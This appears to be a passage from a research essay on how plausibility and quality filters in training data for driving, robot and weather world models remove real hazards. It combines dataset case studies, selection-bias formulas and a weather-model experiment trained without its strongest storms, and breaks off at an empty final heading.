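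The developers still have a good argument for the rule. An apparent crash is much more likely to be a labelling error than a real crash, as with overlaps in other driving logs, and a benchmark that scored policies against faulty labels would be useless. The rule also keeps many hazardous scenes, because it depends only on how the recording car's driver performed. For example, it keeps a scene in which a child runs into the road and the driver slows down in time.

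Filtering is most likely to remove the hazards that the human driver handled badly. Removing them creates survivorship bias even if the original recordings had none. This matters for world models because their developers use NAVSIM too. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), a paper on a driving world model, describes the benchmark's current scoring, under which a policy loses no points for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in that scene. Developers could use the same idea to keep more of the scenes where the human scored badly, since a faulty label would no longer lower a policy's score. But a policy that repeated a human's real mistake would also lose no points.

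### Video collections

Developers of video world models start with far more footage than they can use. NVIDIA's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reports that the company began with about 20 million hours of video for its first Cosmos models and kept about 100 million clips, each 2 to 60 seconds long, for the main stage of training. Even if every clip lasted a full minute, they would total less than 1.7 million hours, or about 8% of the original footage. A later version, Cosmos-Predict2.5, used 200 million curated clips.

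Most of the Cosmos rules concern picture quality and usefulness. NVIDIA removed clips in which nothing moved and clips with random or abrupt camera motion. It also removed clips with overlaid text and the 15% that scored lowest on a video-quality model. It excluded animation and video games, which often break the laws of physics. Removing near-duplicates cut the data by about another 30%.

These steps are reasonable for a model that has to generate clear, realistic video, and none of them targets accidents. But they could easily remove a larger share of crash footage than of ordinary driving, because a dashboard camera usually shakes violently in a crash, and many accident videos online are blurred or have a date and speed printed across the picture. The size of this effect is unknown because NVIDIA has not published how common dangerous clips were before and after filtering.

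NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1, a driving policy, on 80,000 hours of curated recordings that it has not released, according to *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) by KE:SAI, a research group that publishes open driving models. KE:SAI thinks NVIDIA probably selected those hours from more than a million. If so, NVIDIA left out over 90% of the recorded driving, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the selection favoured hazards or avoided them.

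Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, mainly describes balancing its data. In *GAIA-1* (2023), which introduced the first of its world models, Wayve explains how it sampled from 4,700 hours of driving in London. It sorted the recordings by features such as location, weather, steering and speed, and gave each one a weight of

w = 1 / √p

where p is how common its features are. A kind of driving that is 100 times rarer than another in the recordings is then only 10 times rarer in training. To achieve this, the sampler skips many common examples at random. Wayve therefore leaves out data too, but an unusual example becomes more likely to stay, whereas an anomaly filter would make it more likely to go. Balancing also gives more weight to any artefact that looks like unusual driving. Its successor GAIA-2 trained on about 25 million two-second sequences from Britain, Germany and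 the United States.

### Robot recordings that show only success

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, in which a person guides the robot through a task. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) write in *MiraBench*, a benchmark for robot world models, that failures in this data are sparse, filtered out or missing. They describe excluding failures as a norm in data collection.

The norm of deleting failed demonstrations makes sense for training a policy by imitation. If a robot copies a demonstration in which the gripper closes too early and drops the cup, it learns to drop cups. But a world model has to predict what happens when the gripper closes too early, and the failed attempt is a correct record of that. A developer who trains a world model on a dataset built for imitation therefore loses accurate information about physics, even though the reason for deleting it doesn't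 apply.

Yang and colleagues suspect that robot world models often predict success for actions that should fail because failed attempts are missing from their training data. They found this tendency in all 12 model configurations they tested. They did not train a model with failures included, and they do not estimate how many failures researchers deleted and how many they never recorded. An operator who sees an attempt going wrong may stop and start again, leaving no failure to filter out.

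### Checking and correcting instead of deleting

Developers can often check whether a strange event was real against another record of it. Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, concluded that cleaning the published numbers alone could not repair NGSIM's errors. In *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras* (2024), they went back to the original film from Interstate 80. Most of the seven cameras' views overlapped slightly, but the NGSIM team had assumed that each view began exactly where the last one ended. This mistake gave vehicles false speeds and accelerations as they passed from one camera to the next.

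Coifman and Li tracked the vehicles again by hand. Their version contains 23% more vehicles than the standard dataset and follows them over a 14% longer distance. They found that some strange readings had a simple cause that a filter would have hidden. Of the work described here, theirs comes closest to an audit of a trajectory dataset, but they checked accuracy and did not count hazards. The work required the original video and a great deal of manual effort to cover about 15 minutes of traffic.

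The movements of other road users can serve as a check on recorded data. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) describes a scene in which the left-turn light is recorded as red, but several waiting vehicles set off and cross the line. A filter for impossible or illegal behaviour might delete all of these vehicles. The researchers instead took their movements as a sign that the recorded light was wrong, and developed a method to correct such errors automatically. This also protects real violations, because a car that runs a red light stands out once the lights are correct.

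Developers can also keep suspicious examples and label them. Wang and colleagues labelled each step of simulated traffic as normal or abnormal, and about 13% of the steps were abnormal. In the training set, collisions made up 38% of the abnormal steps and jittery movement made up 5%. Separate labels let a developer remove the jitter and keep the collisions for inspection. A toolkit by Glasmacher and colleagues marks unusual driving in real recordings without deleting it. Neither group tested whether a world model trained on labelled data predicts hazards better than one trained on filtered data.

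### Mining for rare events

Another approach is to search a large archive for the events that a filter might remove. *DrivingDojo Dataset* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a training set for driving world models. Its clips come from 900,000 videos, or about 7,500 hours, recorded by automated delivery vehicles of the Chinese company Meituan. The team kept about 18,000 clips, or 150 hours, and discarded 98% of the footage.

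It chose many of those clips because something had gone wrong, such as the automatic emergency brake firing or a safety inspector taking control of the vehicle. People also searched the archive for rare sights such as animals crossing the road and objects falling off vehicles. About 3,700 clips show unusual objects, weather or events of this kind. Emergency brakes can also fire for no reason, but here a false alarm still leads to the clip being kept and looked at.

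The team then trained the same video model on different datasets and compared its output with real driving videos from a separate collection. On a standard measure of the difference, where lower is better, the model scored 581 with no further training, 395 after training on nuScenes, 344 after training on DrivingDojo and 321 after training on the separate collection itself. Training on DrivingDojo therefore made the videos more realistic overall. But the test used 256 randomly chosen clips, few of which are likely to show an emergency, so it does not show whether the model became better at predicting one. The footage had also been partly filtered before it was recorded, so some rare events may have been lost before the search began.

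That problem is greater for anyone who mines a public dataset. In *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted 7.31 million encounters between road users from five existing collections, including Waymo and nuPlan. This makes merging, crossing and close following much easier to find, but it cannot restore an encounter that Waymo's smoothing had already softened.

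### Judging plausibility by real crashes

Ordinary filters treat an event as plausible if it resembles normal driving. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead asked whether a dangerous manoeuvre resembles what people do in real crashes. They wanted to create dangerous situations for training driving policies, not to clean data, and found that existing methods produced drivers too aggressive to be believable.

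Stoler and colleagues first trained a neural network to place similar driving behaviour close together, using everyday Waymo recordings automatically sorted into safe, neutral and unsafe. They then refined it with surveillance videos of real accidents. From about 1,000 videos they selected 144 crashes and extracted the paths of 385 road users involved. People labelled what each road user did. Braking or swerving to reduce the danger was very common. The researchers point out that large driving datasets contain no examples of people trying to soften a crash they cannot avoid.

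To create a dangerous scene, the system proposes 32 possible paths for another vehicle and keeps the six that come closest to the car under training. It then picks the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour. Stoler and colleagues added this step to two existing methods, CAT and SEAL, and trained driving policies on the results.

| Outcome | CAT | CAT with RCG | SEAL | SEAL with RCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
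| Trips completed | 36.8% | 40.4% | 39.8% | 42.8% |
| Crashes | 28.5% | 28.6% | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| Left the road | 34.7% | 31.0% | 28.9% | 26.5% |

The policies completed more trips, an average relative gain of 9.2%, but crashed about as often as before. Almost all the improvement came from their leaving the road less often. The crash videos helped, since the SEAL version completed only 38.4% of its trips without them.

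A score like this could in principle keep a plausibility filter from deleting recordings of real hazards. The developer would check any recording that looked strange but resembled a known crash before deleting it. Nobody appears to have tried this on a world model's training data. The crash records also have gaps, because Stoler and colleagues left out videos that were hard to track, videos that began too late, and collisions that nobody could have avoided. These exclusions make sense for training a policy, which can learn little from a crash it could not have prevented, but a safety evaluator needs to include such crashes to estimate how often they happen.

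### The Antarctic ozone record

The best-known story about a plausibility check hiding a real danger concerns the ozone hole. In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported, from ground measurements, that ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen steeply each spring since the 1970s. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over all of Antarctica since 1978, but NASA had announced nothing. According to the popular version, NASA missed the hole because its software automatically discarded the low readings as errors.

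Richard McPeters, one of the NASA scientists who worked on the satellite data, corrected this in an account that the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim published in 1990. The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of how much ozone lies overhead, but did not delete them. Nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. In 1984, before the British paper came out, the team noticed a sudden increase in low values from October 1983, decided they were real, and submitted a paper for a conference the following summer. Farman and his colleagues published first, and McPeters gives them full credit for the discovery.

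The NASA team had also checked its readings against those from the ground station at the South Pole. By the team's account, the station was reporting about 300 Dobson units at the time, which suggested that the satellite was wrong. The station's figures turned out to be wrong instead. Because NASA still had the flagged readings, its scientists could go back to them, and in 1986 they published satellite maps showing that the ozone hole was about as large as Antarctica.

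## What removing data does to a fitted model, in theory

NASA kept its flagged ozone readings, but a developer who deletes flagged examples trains the model on a different distribution from the one on the road. A short formula gives the difference between the two distributions.

Let x be a situation, such as the positions and speeds of everyone at a junction, and let y be what happens next. Let p(x, y) be how often each pair occurs on the road. Let k(x, y) be the probability that the filter keeps such an example. The cleaned data then follows

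q(x, y) = p(x, y) · k(x, y) / Z

where Z is the share of all examples that the filter keeps. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 again, so the kept examples take over the probability that belonged to the deleted ones.

Engineers fit many generative models by maximum likelihood or an approximation to it, which means adjusting the model m until it gives the training examples the highest possible probability. With plenty of data, the quantity they maximise is

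E_q[log m] = −H(q) − KL(q ‖ m)

H(q) measures how varied the cleaned data is and does not depend on the model. KL(q ‖ m) measures the mismatch between the cleaned data and the model, and is zero only when the two agree. The best possible model therefore reproduces the cleaned data, including its shortage of crashes. More data cleaned the same way, or a larger network, brings the model closer to q, not to p. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, makes the same point about classifiers, which minimise error on the selected examples because they are trained only on those.

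*Mismatched No More* (2021) reaches the same formula without any data cleaning, with the reward in place of k. Its method trains a world model and a policy together, and the ideal world model multiplies each trajectory's true probability by its reward and renormalises. Such a model overestimates how well a policy will do, and the method compensates by altering the reward. A filter that keeps trajectories that end well more often than those that end badly causes the same overestimation, but without the compensation.

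### Filtering on the situation or on the outcome

A world model needs the probability of each outcome given the situation. In the cleaned data this is

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · k(x, y) / Σ p(y′ | x) · k(x, y′)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes y′. If the filter looks only at the situation, k is the same for every outcome and cancels. A filter that deletes 90% of night recordings leaves the model less to learn from, but the remaining night recordings still show how often a night-time encounter ends in a crash.

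Zadrozny tested this on a standard dataset about people by making those under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set. For logistic regression, which estimates p(y | x) directly, the harm shrank as the training set grew. But naive Bayes, which assumes that a person's characteristics are unrelated once the label is known, got worse with more data. The cancellation therefore protects only a model that can represent the true relationship. A large neural network can probably represent it more closely than naive Bayes can.

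If the filter deletes every night recording, k is zero for all of them and the formula gives 0/0. Night driving is then outside the support of the data, which is the set of events with nonzero probability. The true p(y | x) has not changed, but the remaining data do not determine it. Statisticians call this kind of deletion truncation, and *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026) points out that any algorithm must then extrapolate from the region it can observe. The model will still generate night driving if prompted, but its predictions will depend on how it generalises from daytime recordings.

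A filter that looks at the outcome changes the prediction itself. Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of a car, and in that state a collision has probability 0.5. The filter checks for overlapping outlines, so it keeps 10% of the collisions and all of the escapes. The model then learns a collision probability of

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9%

Of 1,000 such encounters, 50 collisions and 500 escapes remain in the training data. Because the situation still appears 550 times, a check for unfamiliar situations would not flag it.

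Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derive this kind of formula for fraud detection, where engineers delete many honest transactions to make fraud less rare in the training data. A filter that deletes collisions works in the opposite direction, making a rare outcome rarer. If it keeps a share β of the collisions and everything else, a true probability p becomes βp / (βp + 1 − p). For β = 0.1 this gives:

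| True collision probability | Learned probability | Understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 10 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 9.1 |
| 50% | 9.1% | 5.5 |
| 90% | 47% | 1.9 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |

The understatement is worst where collisions are unlikely, which covers nearly all driving. In the last row, the situation fully determines the outcome, so there are no escapes to take the place of the deleted collisions. A filter then makes the situation rarer in the data but cannot bias the prediction. Outcome filtering therefore does the most harm when the recording leaves out something that decides the outcome, such as whether a driver was looking at the road.

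A developer who knew β could undo the bias. *Sampling Bias Correction for Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) gives the correction for a filter that depends on both situation and outcome. With two outcomes, the correction requires only the ratio of their keep-probabilities in each situation, so deleting 90% of both the escapes and the collisions would cause no bias. Importance sampling, a rare-event method, uses the same reweighting idea. Reweighting can't correct the bias if the filter deletes every collision, because the data then contains no collisions to reweight.

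β is hard to know because published pipelines come without counts of the real hazards they remove. Zadrozny considers selection that depends on both the situation and the outcome, and concludes that a learner cannot recover the true relationship between them unless it has the information that controlled the selection, for the deleted examples as well as the kept ones. That is a good reason to store every deleted example with the rule that removed it.

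### Deleting a whole clip

Filters often delete a whole clip because of one moment in it, and that also affects what the model learns about earlier moments. Let h(x) be the probability that a clip now in state x will go on to pass the filter. If the current state contains everything relevant to the future, the learned probability of moving from state x to state x′ is

q(x′ | x) = p(x′ | x) · h(x′) / h(x)

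The model therefore learns to avoid states from which clips tend to fail the filter.

Suppose a cyclist ahead has a 10% chance of swerving in front of the car, and half of those swerves end in a collision. The filter again keeps 10% of clips with collisions, and it keeps all the others. It therefore keeps 55% of clips with a swerve and 95.5% of clips overall. A model trained on the filtered clips learns that the cyclist swerves with probability 0.1 × 0.55 / 0.955, or about 5.8%, and that 9% of swerves end in a collision. The overall chance of a collision falls from 5% to about 0.5%. Part of that error comes from the model underestimating how often cyclists swerve, even though the filter has no rule about swerving.

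NAVSIM's rule excluding scenes that the human driver handled badly filters on the outcome in this way, as does keeping only successful robot demonstrations. In robotics, deleting the failures can also hide the effect of the robot's own actions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models Dream of Success* that if the data contains only one action for each context, then for any model that uses the action there is another that ignores it and fits the data equally well. Suppose instead that a dataset of n examples includes m pairs of attempts in which a gripper starts from the same position. In each pair, the gripper closes at the right moment in one attempt and succeeds, and closes too early in the other and fails. A model that ignores the action then has an average training loss of at least (2m/n) · log 2.

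A filter that deletes the failure from each pair removes that penalty. The penalty is also absent if nobody recorded the failures, so the theorem applies whenever they are missing, whatever the reason. Xu and colleagues caution that the theorem does not show that trained networks ignore actions. A network may learn about early closing from other objects or starting positions.

### Real collisions among artefacts

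So far, all the deleted collisions have been real, but most apparent collisions in recorded traffic are artefacts. Suppose a million clips contain 10 real collisions and 90 artefacts that look like collisions, and that the model trained on them reproduces those frequencies.

| Filter | Real collisions kept | Artefacts kept | Estimated rate, as a multiple of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | 90 | 10 |
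| Deletes every apparent collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separates them well | 9 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Deletes half of the real ones | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Without a filter, the car looks ten times as dangerous as it is. If the filter deletes all 100 clips, the car looks perfectly safe. The filter that keeps 9 real collisions and 5 artefacts gives a collision rate 1.4 times the true one. That error is small for such a rare event, because another million clips from the same roads could easily contain 7 or 13 real collisions.

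Filtering makes the estimated rate too low only if the real collisions it deletes outnumber the artefacts it leaves in. Checking this requires counting both, though overlap rules that delete nearly everything probably meet the condition.

A model can produce the correct total collision rate and still be a bad model. In the last row the rate is exactly right, but half of the collisions in the rollouts will be glitches in which cars jump sideways into each other. No policy can avoid these by driving well, and half of the crashes that a better policy might have prevented are missing.

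The third filter keeps 90% of the real collisions and under 6% of the artefacts, so it needs some way to tell them apart. A filter that cannot distinguish them can only keep the same share of each. To get the total right, it would have to keep one clip in ten, or about one real collision and nine artefacts.

Theory suggests this is a common problem. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) starts from the fact that many datasets have a long tail of rare and atypical cases, each with too few examples to learn a general rule from. A model may have to memorise single examples as a result. It has memorised one if it gives the right label after training on it but would probably get the label wrong without it. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) explains that a useful example from the tail can be statistically indistinguishable from an outlier or a labelling mistake. A model that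 must learn the useful ones will therefore also memorise some useless ones. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in machine learning, draws the same conclusion about low-quality examples and rare groups.

A single clip in which a lorry's trailer swings across two lanes could show a jackknifed lorry or a tracking error. With 50 similar clips, a developer could check whether they share a road surface or a camera fault, but one clip offers no such pattern. These papers deal with labelled images and abstract models, not driving. The theory also leaves out that a developer of a world model can often tell a real event from an error by checking the original video or another sensor, as Coifman and Li did.

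*Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (2026) describes an experiment that tests whether cleaning an image collection removes good but difficult images. The experimenters deliberately corrupt between 5% and 40% of the collection, so they know which images are bad. Most of the corrupted images get a wrong label and the rest become visual outliers. The experimenters then run a cleaning method and check whether the good images it wrongly removes come disproportionately from the hardest 10%, 20% or 30% of each class. The paper warns that the difficulty score is related to the score the cleaner uses, so an excess of difficult images would not prove that difficulty caused their removal. The same design would suit driving data. A developer could add artificial tracking errors to recordings with verified near-crashes, then count how many near-crashes the filter deletes along with the errors.

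### When policy rankings survive

Engineers often need to know only which of two policies is safer, and a biased model can still rank them correctly. If the filter removes the same fraction of every kind of hazard and failures are rare, each policy's estimated failure rate falls by about the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. If the filter removes one kind of hazard, the ranking can reverse. The figures in this invented example are crashes per million kilometres.

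| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with running pedestrians | 6 | 2 |
| Crashes with cars that stop suddenly | 1 | 3 |
| True total | 7 | 5 |
| Estimate if the filter keeps 10% of both kinds | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Estimate if the filter deletes all running pedestrians | 1 | 3 |

Policy B is safer, and it still looks safer if a filter removes the same fraction of each hazard. A limit on pedestrian speed, like the one in HERMES, could remove most of the running pedestrians and make policy A look three times as safe as policy B. Real filters are unlikely to remove hazards equally, since crude ones mostly remove the violent events.

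Even equal thinning can change which of two policies looks safer. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that their formula never changes the order of two probabilities, so within any single situation the more dangerous action still looks more dangerous. But the formula shrinks small probabilities by a larger factor than large ones, so it can change the order of averages over several situations. Suppose engineers test only emergencies. Policy C has a 50% chance of crashing in each of them, while policy D has a 90% chance in half of them and none in the rest. Policy D is slightly safer, at 45% overall. In a model whose training data kept 10% of the collisions, policy C appears to crash 9% of the time and policy D 24%. The effect is small in ordinary traffic, where crashes are so rare that the formula shrinks all their probabilities by nearly the same factor, but it can be large in tests that begin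 just before a crash.

Choosing the best of many policies makes the problem worse, because the policy that looks safest may be one whose failures all fall among the deleted hazards. Even with unfiltered data, a planner that searches for high reward can be too optimistic. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines planners that use a learned model to search in this way. In driving, a risky overtake may have ended well only because the oncoming driver slowed down. A planner that conditions on good outcomes can plan as if it could make the other driver slow down. Filtering out the overtakes that ended badly would leave it even less evidence that the good outcome depended on luck.

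### Repeated training on generated data

The effects above come from a single round of filtering. They can build up if a developer trains each new world model on driving generated by the previous one. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality model collapse, though *Position* (2025) lists several competing definitions of the term. The relevant one here is the progressive loss of rare events. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes this as the early stage of collapse, in which information about the tails disappears, and distinguishes it from a late stage in which the output becomes narrow and uniform.

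Collapse can occur without a filter. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) reports two causes: a finite sample cuts off low-probability events, and a model may be unable to represent the true distribution. To illustrate the sampling effect, suppose a hazard occurs once in 100,000 clips, and each model trains on 100,000 clips generated by the previous one and copies their frequencies exactly. The first sample has a 37% chance of missing the hazard. Once absent, the hazard cannot return, so the chance that it has disappeared rises to 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten.

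Selection speeds this up. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that fits a normal distribution, generates new data from it and fits again. The variance falls to zero if the new data replaces the old each time, but settles close to its original value if the developer keeps all the earlier data, including the real recordings. By their formula, it settles at about 99% of the original with 200 samples per round.

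Qiao and colleagues then add a selection step that keeps only the generated samples nearest to a preferred target. The variance then falls to zero even when all the earlier data stays in the training set, because the selected samples come to outnumber the real ones. The decline follows a power law, t^(−ψ), where t is the number of rounds and ψ is larger when selection is stricter. They had in mind hospitals and banks that each judge synthetic data against their own narrow records. A plausibility filter based on ordinary driving would be a similar selection step.

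The three-standard-deviation rule can thin the tails quickly. Suppose a developer fits a normal curve to accelerations, generates unlimited new data from it, deletes everything beyond three standard deviations and fits again. Each round reduces the variance by about 2.7%. After ten rounds the variance is about 24% lower, and events beyond five of the original standard deviations are about 55 times rarer. If the developer adds each filtered batch to the earlier data instead of replacing it, the variance falls by only about 5% over the same ten rounds. Real accelerations do not follow a normal curve, so these numbers are an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast.

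Other theoretical work also supports keeping real data in the training set. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, prove for a simple model of language that collapse is unavoidable when training on synthetic data alone, but avoidable if the synthetic share stays below a certain maximum. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that retraining on outputs chosen by a reward model maximises the expected reward, and gives conditions for stability when each round includes some real data. If the reward is a plausibility score, the model drifts towards the outputs that score highest, and real data limits this drift. Real data gives less protection if the developer has already filtered hazards out of it.

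These results are relevant to filtering only when developers train on generated driving over many rounds. *Context Collapse* reports the criticism that many catastrophic scenarios assume unrealistic training setups. For a world model that trains once on recorded traffic, the losses from the original filter matter much more.

### Recombining ordinary events

However, a world model may be able to predict a crash without having trained on one, because a crash consists mostly of ordinary events. The filtered data still contains cars braking, drivers reacting late and gaps closing, and the laws of motion are the same in an emergency. If the model has learned how each part works, it could predict a combination that the filter removed.

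Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, give a set of conditions under which this works. The state must contain everything that affects what happens next, and the same rules must hold in training and in use. The model must have learned the correct rule for each part of the scene within each regime, such as free motion or contact. Each rule must depend on only a few quantities, so that the rest of the scene can change without affecting it. Finally, training must have covered all the combinations of those few quantities that the new scene requires, within the same regime. If the error in rule i is at most εᵢ, the error in the whole prediction is then at most

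√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²)

where K is the number of rules. This holds even if the full combination is new. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) reaches a similar condition for image generation, and adds that the necessary examples can come from different places. A driving model could learn how a lorry brakes from one recording and what a flooded junction looks like from another.

Whether a filter breaks these conditions depends on its rule. Filtering by anomaly score may delete a rare combination but leave each of its parts elsewhere in the data, in which case the model could repair the loss by recombining them. An acceleration limit removes one end of a quantity's range, so a model trained only on braking up to 4 m/s² would have to extrapolate to 7 m/s². An overlap check removes all contact between vehicles, but this is less damaging than it sounds because a safety evaluator can count a collision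 as soon as two predicted outlines meet, without a prediction of how the cars will bounce or crumple.

Human behaviour is harder to recombine than physics. Whether a conflict becomes a crash depends mostly on how soon somebody reacts, and logs rarely record attention. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) finds that models recombine less well when training gives them coarse or incomplete information about the factors involved. A model that cannot tell an attentive driver from a distracted one has to learn an average reaction. If the filter has deleted the cases in which nobody reacted in time, that average will be too fast, and recombination will carry the error into every new scene. Recombination is therefore a much stronger reply to concerns about filtering by situation than to concerns about filtering by outcome, which teaches the model the wrong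 rule.

Experiments on simple physical systems give mixed results, and they all study events that were rare in training or absent from it, rather than removed by a filter. Nam and colleagues trained models on expert demonstrations of one task, then tested them on other tasks that combined familiar states and actions in new ways. To separate errors in physics from errors in vision, they gave some models the exact positions of all objects. Those models did very well on tasks that required only free movement. After learning to push a block to a target, they steered around the block in 99% to 100% of trials. But models that inserted a peg in 71% to 74% of trials pulled it out in only 17% to 25%. In tasks with a lot of contact, prediction errors often rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

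*What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) tested a fine-tuned video model on higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps than it had trained on, and its error in acceleration nearly doubled. Further training that rewarded the model for obeying Newton's laws reduced the errors, even though it included none of the harder cases. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) presents a video world model that has equations of motion built into its internal code and extrapolates beyond its training data. The paper leaves larger models and richer, real-world scenes to future work.

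*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for the reply. It adapted six video models to show a hanging object during an earthquake. Without having a nonlinear law of motion built in or being rewarded for following it, the models learned the law and followed it in unseen cases, even though its terms accounted for only 0.74% of the object's squared displacement in training. Models can therefore learn an effect that is only faintly present in their training data, though these models failed to make the object swing when they started from a single frame.

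A small number of examples may also help a lot. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 427 hours of data from 210 tasks and found that its false predictions were concentrated where the data was thin. With targeted data collection, they adapted it to new environments using as few as 50 recorded trajectories. If driving models behave similarly, exempting a few dozen real emergencies from the filter could matter far more than their share of the data suggests. Weather researchers have tested recombination on a much larger scale by removing the strongest storms from a model's training data and then having it forecast one.

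## Weather models trained without the strongest storms

A weather model that learns from past weather is a world model of the atmosphere. It predicts the weather step by step, as a driving model predicts traffic. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained one such model on data with and without the strongest storms, then compared the versions on later storms. This comparison is close to the most direct test of a plausibility filter.

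The team knew the storms were real and deleted them to test whether a model can predict events stronger than any it trained on. The results are therefore evidence about how a model behaves when real extremes are missing from its training data, not about how often a filter removes them.

Climate scientists call an extreme event a gray swan if it is physically possible but too rare to appear in the historical record. Sun and colleagues use the term for events stronger than any in a model's training data. They removed severe storms from the training data, which made later severe storms gray swans for the model.

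### Five versions of the training data

The model was FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts 20 atmospheric variables across the globe in six-hour steps. Its training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone (a hurricane or typhoon), the stronger the storm. The team deleted every global snapshot in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This threshold corresponds roughly to Category 3 and above on the five-category scale, and the deletion removed 25% of the data. For a control version, the team removed the same amount of data at random but kept every strong storm. For two more versions, they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin each.

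| Version | Snapshots removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| All data | None | Storms intensify, though somewhat too little |
| Random removal | 25%, none with a strong storm | About the same as with all data |
| No strong storms | All with tropical pressure below 988 hPa | Storms stall or weaken |
| No strong storms in the Western Pacific | Those below 988 hPa in that basin | Storms there intensify, but less accurately than with all data |
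| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | Those below 988 hPa in that basin | Storms there intensify, but less accurately than with all data |

Sun and colleagues trained each version five times from different random starting values, which gave 25 models. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They call these storms Category 5, although the official scale uses wind speed and more than 20 storms reached Category 5 in those years. They ran each forecast from 51 slightly different starting states.

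### Hurricane Lee and the drift back

In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h within 24 hours. The models trained on all the data and those trained on the randomly reduced data predicted this about a day late, and almost all of the 255 forecasts from each group reached Category 5. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first, then slowly recovering, and in none did its pressure fall below 980 hPa in five days. These models predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, with no indication that anything was wrong.

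The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the models trained without strong storms did fairly well for the first day. After that, the predicted storms intensified much more slowly, and their pressure barely dropped below 980 hPa. When forecasts began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, these models weakened it towards the intensities in their training data, even though the starting state already contained a severe storm. A few individual forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

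Part of the stall near 988 hPa may come from how the team had to delete data. FourCastNet's later training stage compares its predictions with the next two snapshots, so the team also deleted the two snapshots before each one below the threshold. A storm at 990 hPa therefore stayed in the data if it levelled off or weakened over the next 12 hours, but not if it deepened past 988 hPa. No remaining example showed a tropical storm crossing that threshold. The same bias arises when a filter deletes a whole clip because of one moment in it. This bias makes the experiment more like real data cleaning, but a less pure test of extrapolation.

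The models trained without strong storms predicted ordinary weather about as accurately as the models trained on all the data, both globally and in the tropics. They also did about as well on Category 1 and 2 storms and on the paths of severe storms. A developer who checked only average error would have had no reason to suspect that severe storms were missing from the training data.

A check on physical consistency would not have helped either. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds circling a real cyclone approximately satisfy

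g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f · V

where g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward pull of the low pressure, and the right side is the outward force on the circling air. Within about 200 km of the centre, neither the models trained on all the data nor those without strong storms kept this balance, and the difference between them was within the margin of uncertainty. Sun and colleagues conclude that the second group failed mainly because it had no examples of comparable strength.

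### Which other storms helped

The reduced data still contained plenty of air pressure below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach it. These storms did not help the model predict severe tropical cyclones, and Sun and colleagues think this is because the two kinds of storm work differently. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from rising moist air, which releases heat as the water condenses, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. A storm outside the tropics draws its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air masses, and its winds have a different pattern. In the tropics, wind speed rises markedly as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa, but elsewhere the link is much weaker and very low pressure often comes with light winds.

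Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Models trained without strong Western Pacific storms predicted intensification for all 13 storms tested there, and for 3 of them did about as well as models trained on all the data. Models trained without strong North Atlantic storms also predicted intensification there, and both groups predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms. This is encouraging because the models could have used clues to location in their inputs to learn separate rules for each ocean.

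The transfer was only partial, and Sun and colleagues suggest that these models did worse than those trained on all the data because they had fewer intense storms to learn from. This explains the Western Pacific result well, since that basin accounted for about half of the removed snapshots. It is a weaker explanation for the North Atlantic, which accounted for only about 9%. Some knowledge of severe storms may therefore be tied to where they occur.

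### Limits of the experiment

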